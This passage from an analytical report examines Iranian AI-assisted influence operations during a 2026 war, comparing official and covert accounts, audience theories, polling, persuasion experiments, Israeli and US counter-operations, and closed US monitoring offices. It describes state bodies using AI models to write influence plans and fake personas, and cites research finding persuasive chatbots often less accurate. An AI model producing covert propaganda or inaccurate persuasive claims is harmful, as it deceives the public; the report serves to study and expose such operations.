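| Embassy jokes and cartoons | About 150 official accounts | Made some of the cartoons | Usually neither content nor speaker | Certain | 896 million views in 50 days, for all posts |
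| Lego-style films | Explosive Media | Animated the films | Usually neither, but the studio hid a customer | The government was a customer; control unproven | At least 83 million views in March |
| Invented Texans, Scots and Irish | About 60 covert accounts | Wrote some posts, made some faces and pictures | Speaker, sometimes content | Almost certainly Iranian, probably IRGC | At most a few hundred followers for each Belfast persona |
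| Instagram network announced in March | 294 Instagram accounts | Made profile pictures | Speaker | People in Iran | About 41,000 followers |
| Instagram network announced in August | 31 Instagram accounts | Made some memes, may have run the accounts | Speaker | People in Iran; US officials said state-backed | About 79,400 followers |
| Bogus Bylines | Real publications, under seven invented names | Revised articles, wrote emails and comments | Speaker | People in Iran, probably a company; client unknown | Almost 100 articles, readership unknown |
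| Claude accounts | Three Iranian state bodies | Wrote plans, reworded state material | Speaker, sometimes content | Named state institutions | No published figure |
| BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War | 41 accounts on X | Made some war videos | Often both | No proven link to the state | More than 1.1 billion views in a month |
| Fake accounts in Cyabra's first study | Accounts on four platforms | Made many of the videos | Often both | Weak | 18 million "potential views" |

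### Whether open channels did better than covert ones

Iran's open channels reached far more people than any covert network that investigators have firmly traced to Iran. Its official accounts averaged about 22,000 views per post during the war, while the posts that OpenAI traced to Storm-2035 typically had 150 to 350. A few very popular posts raise the official average, but Sikora and Bodnar counted 200 official posts with at least a million views in the first 50 days of the war, compared with two in the 50 days before.

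An embassy can seek attention openly, and journalists will quote it because it speaks for a government. A covert operator has to attract readers without alerting investigators, and loses all its followers when a platform closes the account. Some people also read the official accounts for reasons that had little to do with jokes. Six accounts each received more likes during those 50 days than all 150 had received before the war, and two of the six belonged to the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament. Many people presumably read those two to learn what Iran would do next.

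The comparison between covert operations and official accounts depends heavily on who ran BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. The two networks' 41 accounts had more views in a month than the official accounts had in 50 days. ISD found that accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to their posts over 3,000 times. If the Iranian state controlled both networks, its covert operations did better than its official accounts. The covert figures also exclude any operations that went undetected.

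Open channels mostly lied about events, while covert accounts mostly lied about who was speaking. A state newspaper can't pose as a Texan, but a covert account can, and it has little need to invent events such as a burning aircraft carrier when it can use real complaints about petrol prices.

How much AI an operation used had no visible link to how many people it reached. The F/A-18 claim spread around the world with a genuine video, and "We've lost the keys" was a line of text. The three state bodies used Claude for almost everything, but nobody has shown that they reached a large audience. AI mattered more to the cartoons, since a studio of fewer than ten people could hardly have animated so many films so quickly without it.

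### The case that Iran wanted to turn Americans against the war

According to York, experts say that Iran's main goal was to increase anti-war feeling in the United States and press Trump to end the conflict. Darren Linvill, who explains this reasoning in her article, was more guarded. He said that Iran wanted to make the war "as painful as possible for the US and Israel" and that reducing support for Trump and Netanyahu "may ultimately shorten the war".

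1. Iran cannot defeat the United States and Israel by military means.
2. Both leaders need some public support to keep fighting.
3. Messages that reduce this support make each further week of war more expensive politically.
4. A leader who faces that expense may settle sooner, and on terms that suit Iran better.

ASL19 found that Iran's embassies and consulates wrote 55.6% of their posts in English. CSIS notes that Iran's president also addressed Americans directly in an open letter, asking whose interests the war served. CSIS also cites Graphika's discovery of a coordinated campaign that was warning of the high cost of war three days before the first strikes. If Iran was behind it, the original aim was to prevent the war, and Iran could use much the same argument after the war began.

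Iranian state media also widely shared genuine interviews with Joe Kent, who had resigned as Trump's counterterrorism director because he opposed the war. Kent was far more credible to Trump's voters than any Iranian official. Sharing the interviews supports the view in the *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima, that Iran hoped to separate Trump from his movement and the United States from Israel.

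Iran had been trying to appeal to foreigners long before 2026. Narges Bajoghli, the Johns Hopkins expert on Iranian media, says in the same article that the IRGC began investing in media production companies about a decade ago because its older, more religious style did not appeal to foreign audiences. Some older officials resisted the change. After the first strikes killed much of the older leadership, she says, younger people got permission to use global pop culture. Iran's wish to end the war can explain how it used these skills, but it had started developing them years earlier for other reasons.

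Some operations aimed at Americans fit Linvill's explanation less well. Meta does not list the war among the subjects of the meme accounts it announced in August, and the accounts posing as Scots had been active since 2021. These operators seem to have had a longer-term interest in aggravating Western disputes. Linvill's research describes the Clemson network this way too, so he is probably explaining what the accounts did after 28 February, not why anyone created them.

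On 28 June, ten days after the two governments signed their memorandum, News Radio KOTA's *Iran targets US with psychological warfare campaign to manipulate Americans, embarrass Trump* (2026) reported that analysts saw covert accounts on X working to undermine Trump's nuclear deal. If the analysts were right, these operators were attacking an agreement that was supposed to end the war. They may have wanted better terms or worked for people in Tehran who opposed the deal. An influence campaign run by several state bodies and contractors may have more than one aim.

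### The case that Iranians were the main audience

Mahsa Alimardani gave Tuquero a different account, saying that the image of an "oppressed yet militarily victorious" nation is central to the regime's story of the war. Pictures of dead children support the claim of oppression, and invented strikes on American bases support the claim of victory. The combination suits supporters at home, who need to believe both that their cause is just and that their side can win.

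This message seems to have had less appeal in the West. In the CSIS study of Bluesky, posts carrying it received fewer reposts than others, though CSIS could not establish that the accounts were Iranian. If Iran's propagandists chose messages only for their effect on Americans, they had good reason to drop this one.

Iran has traditionally aimed its information campaigns at its own people. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Use of Information Warfare* (2026) traces this to the 1979 revolution, when slogans against America and Israel served to unite Iranians behind the new government. Max Lesser thinks the fake F-35 wreckage of 2025 had a similar purpose.

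There is direct evidence that government supporters saw such material. An animation showing an effigy of Trump and the coffins of American soldiers played at a state-run rally in Tehran on 29 April, according to a photo caption in an article by Brandt. Brookings published a photograph of a woman at another rally, on 6 April, holding up a phone with an AI-generated picture of Mojtaba Khamenei in an IRGC uniform.

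The internet shutdown limits this explanation. Most Iranians could not have seen an embassy's joke on X in April, although state television and domestic messaging platforms could carry the same material. The embassies' posts were therefore probably meant mainly for foreigners. State media could still show Iranians that people abroad were laughing at Trump, so posts that succeeded in English may also have helped morale at home.

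Some of the work directed at Iranians abroad is not meant to persuade them. Emerson Brooking told Tuquero that the apparatus behind the social media campaigns also threatens and spies on Iranian Americans. The bursts of hostile replies under Iran International's posts may not be meant to persuade either, since people who expect them may decide not to comment.

### The Arab world, Africa and the Global South

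Awasthi (2026), in *Inside Iran's Information War on the US*, argues that Iran addressed Americans, Israelis, Arabs and Iranians at the same time, partly to deter neighbouring governments from supporting the American and Israeli campaign. That aim would explain some fakes that make little sense as appeals to American voters, such as the posts Cyabra found claiming that Iran had hit the Burj Khalifa in Dubai and oil refineries in Saudi Arabia. Such claims could frighten people in the Gulf and lead them to ask whether hosting American bases was worth the danger.

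The languages of the embassies' posts are only limited evidence of whom the posts targeted. Spanish came second at 9.9%, ahead of Arabic at 7.4%, French at 4.9% and Turkish at 3.7%. Arabic readers were the main target of the older Twitter operations that Alimardani studied with Mona Elswah, but they were plainly not the main target here. However, an embassy normally writes for its host country, so these percentages partly reflect where Iran has embassies. The count also leaves out Iran's Arabic television channels.

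The heavy use of English does not prove that the audience was American. The Iranian diplomatic missions with the most likes included the embassies in South Africa, India and Zimbabwe and the consulate in Hyderabad, all in countries where many people read English. Alimardani says that messages about anti-imperialism and the Palestinians do well in the Global South and on the Western far left. South Africans who share jokes about Trump put no direct pressure on him, but they may make it harder for their government to side with the United States.

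Covert operators also targeted African audiences. The network that Meta found addressing Nigeria and South Africa targeted people in Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan as well. Its operators put activist symbols over profile pictures of local people and posted in genuine activist groups on Facebook. They argued against normal diplomatic relations with Israel, a goal that would have made sense even without the war. The network's pages had about 12,800 followers.

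ISD concludes that the two large networks on X had another aim, which was to amuse people rather than convince or deceive them. That fairly describes their style, but amusing posts can also convey a political message, and false reports of captured American soldiers are not obviously entertainment. If the owners were mainly after money, they may not have cared what anyone believed.

Linvill's explanation best fits the English-language cartoons, the invented American columnists and the personas who complained about the war. Morale at home and deterrence in the Gulf better explain the false claims of victory. One picture can also serve several purposes. An image of a burning aircraft carrier might encourage Iranians, worry Saudis and persuade Americans that the war was going badly.

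Anthropic's account of what the three propaganda bodies asked Claude to produce is the closest thing to evidence of intent from inside the state. The requests included a plan for influence abroad and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral, which supports the view that Iranian institutions cared about both foreign and domestic audiences. The requests do not show which audience mattered more to the people in charge.

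### What the polls can show

American opposition to war with Iran was already high before the 2026 campaign. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 60% of Americans opposed their military getting involved and 16% supported it. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month, a CNN poll found that 56% disapproved.

In mid-March 2026, Ipsos found that 58% of Americans opposed the strikes and 78% opposed sending ground troops. CSIS cites another poll in which 61% disapproved of the war. These polls asked different questions about different events, so they cannot be combined into a single trend, but they show that most Americans opposed the war before Explosive Media made its first film in English.

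Iranian propaganda might still have helped prevent the rise in support that presidents often get at the start of a war, but there are simpler explanations for why Trump gained so little. The Soufan Center points out that he gave several different reasons for the war, never made the case to Congress and kept changing what would count as victory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others also suggested that Israel had helped steer the United States into the conflict, so Americans could hear the cartoons' accusation from their own government.

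The war's real effects also gave people reasons to oppose it. Americans were dying, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz. If opposition had risen sharply in March, a poll could not have separated the effect of a film about petrol prices from the effect of the prices themselves.

The last step in Linvill's argument is also uncertain, because public opposition does not necessarily change policy. Public opinion may have been one reason for the April ceasefire, which lasted only three months. The costs of the fighting and of the closed strait could also explain the ceasefire, and nobody has shown that Iranian propaganda played any part.

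### Why views and followers cannot settle the question

View counts are a poor guide to what people think, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on the screen, even if the user scrolls past. The published totals also rarely separate views by country, so it is unclear how many of the 24.1 million views of the video in which Jesus attacks Trump came from Americans.

A larger problem is that viewers' opinions do not show whether a cartoon persuaded them. If 90% of a cartoon's viewers oppose the war, the cartoon may have changed their minds, or they may have watched it because they already opposed the war. Linvill observed that the cartoons spread in communities already critical of the war, which favours the second explanation. He also told York that Iran had gained "more support than they might otherwise have". He may be right, but audience figures cannot test this claim because they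 do not show how much support Iran would have had without the campaign.

Iran could have persuaded over a million Americans without any visible effect in the polls. If one American adult in ten saw the cartoons, and one in twenty of those people switched from supporting the war to opposing it, national opposition would rise by half a percentage point, or roughly 1.3 million people. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so two such polls would have to differ by more than four points before the change was clearly more than chance.

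Myers and colleagues reported that, in experts' view, the campaign appeared to have increased anger and unease about the war, but they noted that its impact was hard to measure. Brandt likewise cautions that reach does not necessarily mean persuasion, though she also says Iran's approach is "working". Both judgements rest largely on how much attention Iran attracted.

### Experiments on AI propaganda

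In an experiment, researchers avoid these problems by dividing people at random into two groups, showing the propaganda to one and comparing the two groups' answers. Because the groups were alike at the start, a clear difference between their answers is probably due to the propaganda.

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, published by Josh Goldstein and colleagues in 2024, reports an experiment with 8,221 Americans. The researchers took real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a typical claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and nearly 44% of those who read the AI version.

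So even an old model could write propaganda almost as persuasive as the original. But the participants had to read the article and answered immediately afterwards. Many of the claims were also about subjects Americans had no firm opinion on, such as whether Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay for a border wall. It should be much harder to change someone's view of a war that is on the news every night.

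*Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 paper by Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues, examined a website with ties to Russia that published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it started using AI. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is better evidence of what an actual propaganda operation gains from AI, and the gain was mostly in quantity. An operation like Bogus Bylines might benefit similarly, as long as editors kept accepting its articles.

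AI may persuade people more through conversation than through articles. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models, and reported in *Science* in December 2025 that a conversation changed opinions more than a written message did. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the most persuasive models were often less accurate. The advantage of conversation matters for accounts run by AI agents, which can answer each person individually. Iran's known operations in 2026 mostly broadcast posts or left short comments, and none is known to have held long political conversations with large numbers of Americans.

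Research outside the laboratory has found much less effect. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* compared Americans' survey answers with the Russian propaganda in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of those who saw a lot of it were strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. It was not an experiment and covered only one platform, but its result is a good reason to doubt that propaganda viewed millions of times has persuaded a similar number of people.

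None of these studies tested a Lego-style film or an embassy's joke. Articles that make claims are easier to test because researchers can ask people whether they believe the claims. A cartoon might make someone less hostile to Iran or more willing to laugh at the president, and a question about facts wouldn't measure that.

### What Iran's opponents did

Israel, or people working for it, appears to have used AI in covert operations of its own. In June 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where the government holds many political prisoners. Citizen Lab (2025) found a network of more than 50 X accounts that timed posts closely to the attack and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. One account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate while the bombing was apparently still under way, and some news organisations repeated it as genuine. That coverage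 would put the video in Category Four on the Breakout Scale, the same category as the invented journalists.

Linvill's group at Clemson first noticed the network and passed it to Citizen Lab. The main evidence for Israeli involvement is that the operators seemed to know about the attack in advance. Citizen Lab judged that the evidence best fitted an operation run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor it closely supervised. This attribution depends more on inference than the one for the Clemson network, where location data pointed to Iran.

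Meta's August report describes a much larger operation run from Israel. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts with about 248,000 followers, more than three times the number who followed the Iranian meme accounts. The operators worked for hire, spreading messages against Iran's government and running campaigns in seven other countries. Meta does not name the clients or say how many of the followers were Iranian, so it would be wrong to describe the whole network as an Israeli government operation against Iran.

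Americans may also have been a target. On 17 July, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, publicised a *Time* report that Brad Parscale, Trump's former campaign manager, had been accused of running a covert online operation for Israel's government aimed at young conservatives and Trump's political base. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail, ABD'deki muhalifleri susturmak için yine ABD halkının dolarlarını kullanıyor*, Araghchi used the report to argue that Israel had manipulated the United States into a war it could not win. The report was more useful to him than a fake persona because it came from an American magazine and he could cite it under his own name.

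NIAC's *Engineered Fear* argues that Israeli AI disinformation also targeted Iranians abroad. NIAC is an Iranian-American advocacy group with its own political position. The paper describes attacks on journalists, including Farnaz Fassihi of the *New York Times*, who took an investigation by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* as confirmation that the smears against her were organised. Genuine opponents of the Iranian government can also harass journalists this way, so each case needs its own evidence.

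Other messages were openly attributed. Netanyahu addressed Iranians in Persian through an AI-generated voice. Because he spoke as himself, his message had more in common with the Iranian embassies' cartoons than with the accounts that Citizen Lab found.

The White House posted videos that mixed real footage of strikes on Iran with clips from films and computer games, including *Braveheart* and *Mortal Kombat*. York calls one of them an AI video, though an editor could have spliced such clips together without AI. Viewers knew the videos came from the White House, and most of the explosions were real, but Awasthi notes that the videos showed only successful strikes and no casualties.

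Awasthi judges the American videos weaker than Iran's because they were aimed mainly at Americans and did little to build support for the war. She is right about the audience, but the polls cannot show whether the videos built support, for the same reason they cannot show that Iran's cartoons worked. The White House was also trying to change the minds of people who already opposed the war, which is harder than entertaining them.

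The United States has run covert campaigns in the region too. In 2022 Meta removed a network that posted in Persian, Arabic and Russian, and linked it to people associated with the American military. Brandt now advises her government to avoid such operations altogether, arguing that Americans are not good at them and that the damage from exposure outweighs any brief benefit.

### The American offices that closed

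Three American offices that tracked foreign influence operations had closed or lost their separate role before the war began. Congress let the legal mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse in December 2024, and Rubio closed its replacement in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would fold the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt used to lead, into other parts of her organisation.

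Members of the administration argued that these offices had helped suppress Americans' opinions. The worry has some basis, since the Global Engagement Center's Iran project ended up attacking journalists and activists. But the government could have set stricter rules for how the offices dealt with Americans' speech and still kept the units that studied foreign operators.

The US government still gets some information about the threat, so Brooking's complaint that it has blinded itself goes too far. Meta passed information to American law enforcement in August 2026, and in September officials knew enough to tell the *New York Times* about Iranian AI agents. The greater loss may be in what the public learns. In August 2024, the FBI and two other agencies publicly accused Iran of hacking Trump's campaign. In 2026, the public learned about the agents from officials speaking to a newspaper, with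 no published evidence that outsiders could check.

Companies have taken over much of the work of detecting influence operations, but each sees only the activity on its own services. Brandt wants AI companies to report more systematically, because they can see operators using their models to write promotional material and even performance reviews. That would help with ChatGPT and Claude, but not with models that operators run on their own computers. Outside researchers have also had less data since Twitter stopped publishing the posts of accounts it attributed to governments, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Elswah and Alimardani's study depended on those posts.

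Money is the hardest thing for any of them to trace, as OpenAI found with Bogus Bylines. With a court order, the FBI can demand records from American banks, phone companies and web hosts, and compare those records with intelligence that no company has. The FBI still has those powers, but it no longer has the task force that Congress and the platforms expected to use them against operations like this one.
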